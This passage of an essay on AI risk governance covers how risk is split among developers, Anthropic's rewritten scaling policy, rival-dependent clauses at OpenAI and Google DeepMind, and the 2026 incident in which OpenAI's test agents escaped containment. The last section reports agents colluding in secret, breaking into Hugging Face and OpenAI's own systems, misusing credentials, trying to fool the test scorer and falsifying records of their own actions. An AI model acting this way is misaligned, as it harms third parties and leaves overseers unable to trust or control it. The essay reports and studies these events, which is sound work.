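Marginal risk is sometimes the right measure. If a textbook already explains something clearly, a chatbot that repeats it may add little danger. Koessler and colleagues thought that limits should usually refer to the increase in risk where AI worsens an existing danger such as cybercrime. They wanted the increase measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. But they found it unclear whether the baseline should include existing AI systems and, if so, which companies' systems. They also warned that if companies include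 the systems they expect rivals to release, each may behave recklessly partly because it thinks the others will.

The choice of baseline can make a large difference within a single document. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses a fixed 2021 baseline for biological and chemical threats, so a rival's release can't make OpenAI's model look safer. But the framework also uses the concept of marginal risk, which *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) interprets as making OpenAI's assessment depend on what other actors do. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold of September 2025 refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. In the invented example, a baseline without AI would give every developer 50 points, and none would pass a five-point limit. The most permissive test would be whether a model uniquely makes a threat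 possible. Two models that could supply the same help would both pass, because neither would be unique.

The disaggregated position handles this problem fairly well, because its defender can insist that each company count what its system would do if the others did not exist. The resulting figures can't be added up to measure the total, since five times 50 points is more than 100%, but they stop each company from using the others as an excuse. Häggström listed "if we don't do it, someone else will" among the likely reasons companies press ahead. He added that explaining behaviour does not excuse it, and compared this reasoning to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players who each pursue their own advantage both end up worse off.

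### Hansson's equitable system of risk-taking

Adding up risks shows how large a danger is, but not whether one person may expose another to it. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, argued that the main moral theories have no good answer to this question. In one of his examples, the manager of a chemical factory with a gas leak can either send in a repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which would expose each of 10,000 neighbours to a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. Sending the repairman minimises the expected number of deaths, at 0.9 against 10, but Hansson thought a rational person might refuse to send him because it would be unfair to him.

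Theories based on rights have the opposite problem. If any increase in the risk of killing someone violates that person's rights, nobody may drive a car in a town where other people live. The philosopher Robert Nozick saw that a cut-off for small probabilities would be hard to defend in a tradition where stealing even a penny violates a right. Requiring everyone's actual consent is no better, because any resident could then veto another's driving or coal heating.

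According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hansson's own proposal begins with a right not to face risks from other people's actions. Other considerations can override this right, including fair exchange. If one person may endanger another by driving, the other may do the same in return. In a modern society, the exchange has to cover many different risks and benefits. Exposing someone to a risk can then be acceptable if it is part of an "equitable social system of risk-taking that works ...".

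This supports holism because a safety framework contains little of the information needed to apply the criterion. For example, five developers might expose a farmer to danger even though she never uses AI, owns no shares in technology companies and imposes nothing similar on them. The arrangement may still be fair to her if she gets better medicines or a share of the tax on AI profits, and if someone would compensate her for an injury. These conditions depend on hospitals, tax authorities and courts as much as on AI companies. The arrangement might also stop benefiting her if a sixth developer joined.

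The encyclopedia, however, says that exposure is acceptable *if* it belongs to such a system, and offers this as one possible part of a solution. To condemn a careful developer in a country without the right institutions, a holist needs the stronger claim that exposure is acceptable *only if* it belongs to one. In a very unjust society, that claim would seem to forbid ordinary driving too. It is more plausible for grave dangers that a few companies impose on everyone else, since no everyday exchange of risks makes those fair.

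Under this criterion, a holist also cannot defend a regime by its total benefits, because the system must work to the advantage of the particular person exposed. Hansson had criticised ordinary risk-benefit analysis for relying on totals in this way. In his example, a polluting Swedish factory's economic benefits to the whole population outweigh the health risks, but its neighbours bear all the risks and receive only a small share of the benefits.

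### Justifying each risk to each person

A defender of the disaggregated position can start from the same right and hold that every developer must justify its own risk to each person it exposes. Häggström's example fits this view. A taxi driver asks you and your family whether he should jump an opening bridge, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse, and you wouldn't need to know what other taxis were doing. A developer's 1% risk seems objectionable in the same way, whether there are five developers or one.

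This is also a good reply to holists who rely on Hansson. A country's traffic rules may be fair and benefit everyone, but that does not entitle a driver to jump a bridge with passengers in the car. Hansson could agree, since he thought it morally important who takes a risk or imposes it on others, and with what intention.

The holist's best answer concerns smaller risks. Suppose each of the five developers separately offers the farmer enough benefit to make its 0.2% risk worth taking. She might reasonably accept any one offer but refuse all five together. So whether one developer can justify its risk to her depends on the other four.

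Individualists, who think that risks must be justifiable to each person, can accept this too. They usually object to letting gains for some outweigh losses for others, but they have no reason to object to adding up all the dangers that one person faces. If the farmer can reasonably accept a 1% risk and six developers each want to impose 0.2%, the total is too high and at least one of them must impose less. Her relation to any single developer doesn't settle which one, so the developers need a common rule and someone with the authority to make it.

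It is also unclear how a developer could justify a risk to eight billion people. Requiring each person's permission would give everyone a veto. Häggström concluded that informed consent, as doctors use the term, does not suit engineering projects that affect whole societies. He asked instead for collective democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. Only political institutions can meet that demand. The individualist view is also not well developed. Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, wrote that there had been few attempts to work out which risks are acceptable given people's rights, and that these had not got beyond "philosophical sketches".

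### What researchers propose, and who would set the limit

A risk budget requires numbers that can be added together. Most safety frameworks don't contain any, because they rely on capability thresholds rather than risk thresholds. A risk threshold limits how likely and how severe a harm may be. For example, it might forbid any release that raises the chance of a cyberattack of a given size by more than a stated number of percentage points.

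Koessler and colleagues recommended in 2024 that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They thought estimates of AI risk were still too unreliable to be the only basis for a release decision. They also worried that a firm limit would tempt companies to produce low estimates. As one remedy, they suggested having different assessors each estimate a single step towards a biological attack, which makes it harder to bias the final figure.

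They called regulators "the most legitimate actors" to set the limit, but still encouraged companies to start experimenting with their own risk thresholds. Regulators would have to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of precautions should count, and how cautious to be when the estimates are uncertain.

The 2026 paper by Anterola and colleagues proposes common floors, which are minimum trigger points that would apply to every company and be measured in the same way. Companies could still adopt stricter limits. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, the method starts from expected harm, which is the number of attempts per year multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds and the average damage from a success. For example, a hundred attempts a year with a 10% success rate and $1 million of damage per success would give an expected harm of $10 million a year.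 The added risk from AI is the difference between expected harm with AI and without it.

For cyberattacks, the lowest floor depends on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model completed the whole attack within a fixed computing budget. No model from before 2026 had done so. Of two models released in April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two attempts out of ten, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in three at first and six in a later evaluation. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as "High" risk under its framework, while Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. A common floor would have applied to both. The rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. This is supposed to prevent one lucky attempt from deciding the outcome, but with the kind of interval the rule uses, a single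 success is enough to meet the requirement.

Anterola and colleagues estimated that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview could add about $67.9 billion a year in expected harm. Keeping that harm below $1 billion would mean limiting criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what public access allows. They stressed that they based these numbers largely on their own assumptions and left out the ways AI can help defenders. The trigger does not depend on the dollar figures.

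The floors apply to each model separately, so they do not limit the combined harm from five developers. If five companies each released a similar model and kept its added harm just below $1 billion, the total could approach $5 billion, though it would be lower if criminals used the models as substitutes for one another. A common floor makes the companies' limits comparable, but limiting the total would require a joint limit.

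They could not set a floor for biological weapons. Sophisticated modern attacks are so rare that there is almost no record to check an estimate against, and no existing test both covers the whole path from planning to attack and meets their other requirements. For AI systems that speed up AI research itself, they did not estimate harm. They instead proposed a trigger when a model causes progress of at least five times the past trend for at least three months. That pace for three months yields twelve extra months of progress, the same as double the normal speed for a year, which is how they interpreted Anthropic's threshold. On a composite index of test scores, Mythos Preview's progress over Anthropic's model of the previous November was about 2.7 times the trend, so it did not reach the trigger.

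These proposals don't settle what gives the limit its authority. Anterola and colleagues based the research floor on the least demanding wording used by the three leading companies, which they took all three to have "implicitly accepted". That makes it easier for companies to agree, but it gives the public no more say. The $1 billion benchmark for cyberattacks comes from California's legislature, but the state uses it to define the damage from a single catastrophic incident and never chose it as an acceptable amount of expected harm per year.

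They also wrote that enforcing a common floor across companies would require an oversight body that can compel audits and impose consequences, and that no such body exists yet. A national regulator would have a better claim than a company to set the limit, but it answers only to its own citizens, while the risk extends to people everywhere. Häggström therefore wanted strict regulation first in the United States, where the leading companies are, and binding international agreements soon after.

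## Anthropic's 2026 policy: one plan for the company, another for the industry

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, because the total risk from AI depends on several companies, not just one. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do from what it thinks every leading developer should do. The company's reasons resemble the holist's, and the rewrite shows how accepting them can affect a developer's own duties.

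### From a promise to pause to a table with two columns

In the first version of its policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI safety levels, loosely based on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. Each level required stricter security and testing than the one below. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay releases whenever its ability to build stronger models grew faster than its ability to meet these requirements. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

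In a footnote, Anthropic said that it would measure a model's danger against a baseline that excluded other companies' language models, and that a catastrophic risk from their models would not make one from its own acceptable. This is close to the disaggregated position, but Anthropic allowed one exception. It could imagine loosening its rules if, for example, a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help in the defence. It would do so only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

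Version 2.0, of October 2024, widened the exception. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. It would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to act. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the main promise, which was not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels".

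Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped that promise. The company said it faced a collective action problem, in which parties who each act sensibly can all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

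The new policy centres on a table with a row for each of four dangers: known types of chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. One column gives Anthropic's plans, which it expects to carry out whatever other companies do, and another gives its recommendations for the industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026, but none of the revisions changed this division. In April the company stated more clearly that it remains free to pause when the policy does not require it. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, Anthropic states that it would "strongly consider" pausing in such cases, but it could still decide against a pause.

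### What the two columns ask for

The columns can differ widely, as the row on novel weapons shows. To develop a new biological weapon, a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs from leading universities would normally have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Under version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold if it can replace that specialist throughout the process and the weapon could do damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse. In version 3.0 the threshold was significant help towards damage "far beyond" COVID-19, so Anthropic has since lowered the required severity but defined the help more specifically.

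Anthropic itself plans to extend the protections it already uses against simpler weapons to the most likely routes to novel weapons. These protections include security controls and classifiers, which are programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. It will also identify the most worrying routes to an attack and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to them.

Under the industry column, a developer should make a strong argument that its model will not make such attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use its products or steal the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. Even well-funded attackers should be unlikely to get around the safeguards reliably. A company could carry out every measure in Anthropic's own plan and still be unable to make this argument. In the rows on simpler weapons and on sabotage, Anthropic writes that it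 expects to keep meeting the industry standard anyway. It states no such expectation for novel weapons. For automated research, it writes only that it expects to lead the industry and cannot guarantee safety on its own.

Unlike a joint risk limit, the industry standard for novel weapons concerns one developer's own products and weights, so a developer can always meet it alone, if necessary by not building the model. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it wrote that the strongest safeguards in the old policy might be "outright impossible to implement without collective action". That may be true of a company that intends to keep developing more powerful models. Anthropic's argument is therefore about the drawbacks and consequences of stopping, not about whether it can stop.

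### Security that depends on who else follows the rules

One part of the industry standard does depend on other institutions. RAND, an American research organisation, defines five levels of security for model weights. According to Anthropic's announcement, RAND considers the fifth level, which should stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers, "currently not possible". Anthropic recommends roughly the fourth level for novel weapons and automated research, but adds that the right level depends on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible regime that enforces Anthropic's recommendations. Members of such a regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights.

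Suppose a developer worries about criminals and the intelligence services of two countries, Northland and Southland, and Southland's is much more capable. With no regime, the developer needs security that can keep Southland out. If Southland joins a credible regime, security that can keep Northland out is enough. If only Northland joins, the developer needs as much protection as before, because the strongest attacker has not joined.

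The reasoning is that a thief who must apply the same safeguards to a stolen model is less likely to cause a catastrophe with it. A holist can point out that nobody could judge the developer's security by inspecting its building alone, because the same locks might be adequate if thieves had to follow those safeguards and badly inadequate if they didn't. The duty is still the developer's, but it can't decide which countries join an agreement or whether inspectors can catch a member that cheats. A government could sign and go on stealing, so a prudent company would keep its defences up until inspections had worked for some time.

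International rules do not remove the danger from insiders at AI companies. For automated research, Anthropic recommends safeguards that work even against malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the company's chief executive.

### Commitments that a careless rival can switch off

A rival-dependent commitment is a safety commitment whose content or force depends on what competing developers do. Anthropic lists three in an appendix to the policy. The first applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In that case, Anthropic will delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

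If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case for its safety, it also commits to matching or exceeding their overall level of protection, and to delaying if it has to. Finally, if a single competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay.

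None of these commitments requires a delay in the situation that prompted the rewrite, where a close competitor has weak safeguards. The condition that all competitors be safe is also hard to meet, and gets harder as more companies enter the market. If each competitor independently has an 80% chance of being demonstrably safe, the chance that all of them are is 51% with three competitors and 33% with five. The condition fails when evidence of a competitor's safety is missing, just as it does when the evidence shows the competitor is unsafe. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often not know enough to tell whether one of the scenarios applies and will have to use its judgement.

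The promises to delay also cover only part of the table. A model is "highly capable" if it meets the threshold for automated AI research, either because it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost or because AI contributions plausibly double the pace of progress. In July the company clarified that it would not count AI merely offsetting a slowdown from other causes. A model that could help create a novel pathogen, but could not automate research to this extent, would not trigger either promise.

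### When conditional promises can work

The collective action argument is older than the policies. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued that competition could lead companies to invest less in safety than would be good for society, and that responsible development might require solving collective action problems between companies.

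A small example with invented payoffs shows when a conditional promise helps. Two developers each decide whether to be careful or to hurry. Each gets 4 if both are careful and 2 if both hurry. If only one is careful, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. If *p* is the probability that the other developer is careful, being careful brings 4*p* on average and hurrying brings 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Being careful is the better choice if *p* is above two-thirds.

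Each of these developers would like to be careful if the other is, which economists call an assurance game. But if hurrying past a careful competitor brings 5 instead of 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Hurrying is then the better choice whatever the other does, so reassurance doesn't help. A penalty of more than 2 for hurrying would make care the better choice again, but somebody has to be able to impose it.

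Askell and colleagues named five factors that favour cooperation, each of which corresponds to a number in the example: trust that others will cooperate (*p*), a large shared benefit from cooperation (4), little harm from cooperating alone (0), little advantage from exploiting those who cooperate (3 or 5), and a bad result for everyone if nobody cooperates (2).

Anthropic's conditional promises can help in the assurance game by showing competitors that it will be careful if they are. Its new Risk Reports, which describe its models' dangers and safeguards every three to six months, can also help because they raise a competitor's estimate of *p*. But if every company waits for strong evidence about all the others, they may all keep waiting. And if this is really a prisoner's dilemma, only outside enforcement will work. Anthropic thinks its recommendations would probably work best if third parties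 oversaw all the relevant developers and decided whose safety arguments were good enough.

### Why Anthropic changed course, and what its critics say it gave up

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, it had found its thresholds ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But a long laboratory trial had not clearly shown that the risk was high, and stronger models became available before such studies were finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, the requirements at the highest levels were very hard for one company to meet. Anthropic could have defined those levels in a way that made compliance easy, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

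Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, led the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) credited the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with certain weapons. That work required many departments to cooperate, and he believed it would not have happened without such a policy. But the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the next, higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the weights against state-backed attackers by then, except by pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the business severely enough to have a similar effect.

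He also wrote that the company's assessment of risk had felt subject to "distortive pressure". Staff knew the consequences of declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, which gave them a reason to conclude that it hadn't. Koessler and colleagues had feared that firm risk limits would have the same effect. This is a serious objection to a burdensome rule that a company applies to itself, but it is equally an objection to letting the company do the assessment. Outside assessors with no stake in the answer would relieve the pressure without loosening the rule. Some of the pressure also remains under the new policy, because a finding that a model is "highly capable" can still oblige Anthropic to delay.

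Critics thought Anthropic had given up the most important part of its framework. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the abandoned commitments included one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter said the change broke a meaningful promise that people had relied on when choosing careers. Another reported that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens.

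Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. He accepted that the company was responsible for making its promise seem firmer than it was, but was surprised at how few people could say exactly who had promised what. The 2023 text partly supports each side. It allowed changes with the board's approval, but Anthropic also wrote that it expected most of them to be "incremental", and few readers would have thought that described dropping the unconditional duty to pause.

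Another critic in the same discussion objected to treating political will as something Anthropic could only adapt to. A leading developer can influence it, the critic argued, for instance by telling the public that a pause is possible and desirable. On this view, a company that says competition forces it to weaken its promises has a duty to campaign loudly against the conditions that force it. Anthropic partly accepts this. If it justifies going ahead by citing the risk from rivals, it must report what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation.

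In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it would not follow. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and noted that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

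OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in a version from April 2025 that predates Anthropic's rewrite, lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards in an area if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a system with High or Critical capability there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the reduction does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

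The last condition is weaker than it looks. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, and OpenAI normally requires an 8. If a competitor releases a similar system with safeguards worth 3, OpenAI could drop to 4 without breaking this condition. If another competitor then releases one with safeguards worth 1, OpenAI could drop to 2. Its safeguards would still be better than that competitor's, but users would have much less protection than before. Their protection would then depend on the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

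Google DeepMind's clause is broader and less definite. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company describes some of its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, because they protect society effectively only if all relevant developers adopt similar ones. It adds that its own adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other developers do so. The framework includes no procedure for invoking this clause and sets no minimum level for the company's safeguards.

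OpenAI sets its own standard and can depart from it only if a rival's conduct gives it a reason. Google DeepMind leaves more of its standard open from the start. Anthropic is clearer than Google DeepMind about what it will do regardless of others, but for the gravest dangers it calls for a safe result only in its recommendations to the industry. Because all three companies have clauses like these, one careless competitor could weaken all their commitments.

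### Doing more, the same or less

Most philosophical work on what people should do when others fail to do their part is about helping the needy. Suppose ten people should each give £100 towards a rescue, and five refuse. Must the other five give £200 each? Murphy (2000), in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, argued that they need not, because a duty to help should not require a greater sacrifice from anyone than it would if everybody complied. Miller (2011), in *Taking Up the Slack?*, likewise argued that people who have done their fair share do not act unjustly if they decline to do more, and that responsibility for the shortfall remains with those who refused.

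Karnein (2014), in *Putting Fairness in Its Place*, held that we have a duty to take up the slack when others fail to do their share. The unfairness is between the people who ought to help, and the person who needs rescuing should not have to suffer for it.

Neither Murphy nor Miller meant to excuse anyone from their own share, but Murphy's principle could seem to allow a company to do less, because it limits how much a person must sacrifice, not what they must do. Suppose a six-month pause would cost a developer $1 billion if its competitors also paused, and $5 billion if they kept working and took its customers. If the developer has to sacrifice only $1 billion, and the cost is spread evenly over time, it could resume work after about five weeks.

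This reasoning does not apply to the duty to keep one's own risk low, because Murphy's limit concerns duties to help. A brewery that discovers poison in its beer must stop selling it, even if other breweries sell poisoned beer and will take its customers. Losing those customers makes stopping more expensive, but the brewery was never entitled to profit from poisoning people. Similarly, a developer must keep its own risk low even if its rivals do too little. The clauses at all three companies therefore need some other justification.

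Whether it must also do more is less clear. In the earlier example, five developers have a joint limit of 1%, or about 0.2% each. If one of them runs a risk of 0.4%, the other four would have to go down to about 0.15% each to keep the total at 1%. Murphy and Miller can object that this makes the careful developers compensate for the careless one. But the farmer whom all five expose to danger has a strong claim to protection if the extra precautions are a small burden, and Karnein's reasoning supports her. If instead the other four each run a risk of 1%, the fifth cannot bring the total down to 1% even by closing down. It can still give evidence to legislators, share its safety methods and support a law that covers everyone, as Ferretti proposed.

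### "It would achieve nothing" and "it would make things worse"

Companies that want to do less on safety because of their rivals can argue that a pause would achieve nothing, since someone else would create the same danger, or that it would make things worse. These claims are easy to confuse, but they need different evidence and justify different things.

Suppose a careful developer runs a 0.2% risk of catastrophe in a year and its rival runs a 1% risk, for a total of about 1.2%. If the careful developer pauses for the year and nothing else changes, the total falls to 1%. The pause makes things worse only if it causes the rival's risk to rise above 1.2%. If the developer that pauses had a risk of 0.8%, the starting total would be about 1.8%, and the rival's risk would have to rise above that before the pause did any harm. So the more dangerous a company's own systems are, the harder it is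 for the company to show that pausing would be a mistake.

To show that a pause would achieve nothing, a company needs evidence that rivals' models can do the same things, are available at the same time and have safeguards no better than its own. It also needs evidence that people who wanted dangerous help from its model would switch to another. A company may be able to show this for some kinds of misuse, but it is much harder to show for accidents and sabotage by AI systems, because pausing one company's model does not make another's more likely to go wrong. Even where the claim is true, it is a poor justification for not pausing, just as the brewery could not defend itself by proving that its customers would have bought poisoned beer elsewhere.

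The claim that a pause would make things worse is a better justification if it is true, because it appeals to the safety of the people at risk, but it may not be enough. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist called George who needs work and is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research more zealously. Williams denied that this obviously obliges George to take the job. A developer has more to justify than George, because George would slow the research down, while a developer creates a danger of its own in the hope of reducing someone else's.

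The evidence would also have to show that customers, researchers and computing power would move from the company that paused to less careful ones, and that those companies would become more dangerous as a result. They might instead slow down once they no longer faced a strong competitor. The evidence would also have to show that the company's safety research depends on having the newest models, and that the loss of its research and influence, together with the rivals' extra risk, would outweigh the danger it removed by pausing. In version 3.0, Anthropic wrote only that a pause "could" lead to a less safe world, and gave no estimate for any of these steps.

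Its best evidence is that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first Responsible Scaling Policy, and that some companies later built similar defences against biological weapons. This suggests that a careful company at the frontier can make others more careful, although they may have had reasons of their own. But companies that copy a safeguard might also copy a pause or, as the GovAI researchers feared, a weaker policy. Karnofsky doubted that a pause would persuade anyone while the evidence of danger remained unclear, and expected many people to see it as crying wolf. He allowed that stopping unilaterally could one day be the best way to raise the alarm. The training pauses of 2026 offer a first chance to check some of these predictions against what competitors did.

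Someone also has to judge the evidence. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions in an emergency only in consultation with governments. Under the present policy, if the risk from rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report defending the decision. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. This is stricter than leaving the decision to the chief executive, and the public can read most of the reasoning afterwards. But no public authority has to agree, even though Anthropic is making a forecast about its competitors and earns more if people believe it.

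## The agent incidents and training pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models twice in the next three months, although no regulator had told it to. These events are evidence of how far a developer can restrain itself and what it can miss until someone else notices.

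### Who noticed the Hugging Face breach

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, two models took part. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already on sale. The other, which did most of the damage, was a very persistent research model that OpenAI never intended to release. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had turned off safeguards that it uses in its products.

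Warning signs had appeared about six weeks earlier, in late May, when one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which on-call staff traced to an ExploitGym test, but they advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an internal service failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The leaders of that response did not realise that the agents were communicating with one another or why this mattered. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on them.

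The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. The company detected the intrusion, shut the agents out and reported the attack to the police. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company did not yet know whose they were. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. By then, OpenAI's agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems.

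An alert about that second attack, on 19 July, finally led OpenAI to investigate. The next day it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials and that its own evidence included the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI publicly named itself on 21 July. Hugging Face had ended the intrusion and made it public before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, and it took records from both companies to establish the connection. A victim with weaker defences might not have noticed the intrusion.

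The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and some internal data. They also misused Hugging Face users' exposed credentials and took control of a program run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. None of those affected had agreed to take part in a test of OpenAI's models. The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed there was "no malicious intent", though it expected questions about liability. The damage was far below what Alaga and colleagues count as a catastrophe.

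### A dangerous test of dangerous abilities

The release conditions in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not apply to a research model that would never go on sale, and the framework requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level. OpenAI blamed the breach on gaps in containment, monitoring and the handling of warnings, and did not describe it as a violation of the framework. A company can therefore keep all its promises about releases and still have an accident like this one.

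Safety frameworks also depend on tests that draw out a model's full capabilities. OpenAI was following good practice by running such tests, but it exposed other companies to danger. A framework that relies on dangerous tests needs rules for containing them as well as rules for acting on the results. By August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI considered its framework outdated and was rewriting it.

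The test was also faulty. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those were probably impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Agents that could not find a legitimate solution kept looking for other ways to get a passing score. The more effort OpenAI let them spend on a task, the more likely they were to go beyond the limits set for them.

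OpenAI already had some of the means to prevent the breach. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the company's current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke in. Similar monitors already covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these tests. The estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI made the monitors better at spotting this behaviour after it knew what to look for. Still, it supports the disaggregated position, since OpenAI could have extended its own monitoring to these tests without waiting for a law or an auditor.

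On 27 June, the staff on call correctly identified the source of the alert and let the test go on. OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule. When a severe alert comes in, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI's own staff still decide whether an alert is false.

### What outside investigators saw

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their written reasoning shows that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected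 it to help the group.

The outside report differs from OpenAI's technical report on why the agents attacked. OpenAI described the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents believed the scorer would check how they had obtained an answer, although OpenAI's version did not. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have removed their main reason for attacking.

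The second difference concerns the records of what the agents did. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed to falsify these records affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The outside researchers found at least 96 transcripts, out of roughly 1,300, in which an agent had made the record of its own actions inaccurate. All the cases they found were small trials. The two reports may refer to different logs. But the researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication and were not assigned to check its claims, so nobody was responsible for reconciling the two public accounts.

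OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. It chose the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out what its team had seen in May and most of the later attack on its own systems. The terms also excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, its own investigation and its repair plans. The outside researchers could explain what the agents had done, but it was left to OpenAI to explain why it had let the test continue in June. The researchers had six days at OpenAI, whereas METR had proposed a much fuller kind of inquiry. The Decoder reported that METR wanted independent investigators to trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the developer's remedies would work, which could take weeks or months.

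Within these limits, OpenAI was fairly open. It had planned a two-day visit, but invited the researchers back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. They took no fee, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the records. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the researchers could state whether anything important was missing. They wrote that nothing important was missing except where the report said so.

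Wijk and colleagues also acknowledged that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. This concern affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stood by their conclusions. Even investigators acting in good faith have a reason to stay welcome if they need the company's permission, and a legal right of access would remove that reason.

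### Harm that one company cannot see

In September OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing other incidents from the summer. The Insider's *OpenAI приостановила обучение новых ИИ-моделей после серии инцидентов*, a Russian-language article relaying an NBC News report, described agents that had gone beyond their tasks while collecting information from American government websites. On the Education Department's site, they found software developers' keys for accessing government data but collected only public information. Other agents posted public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission online without being asked.

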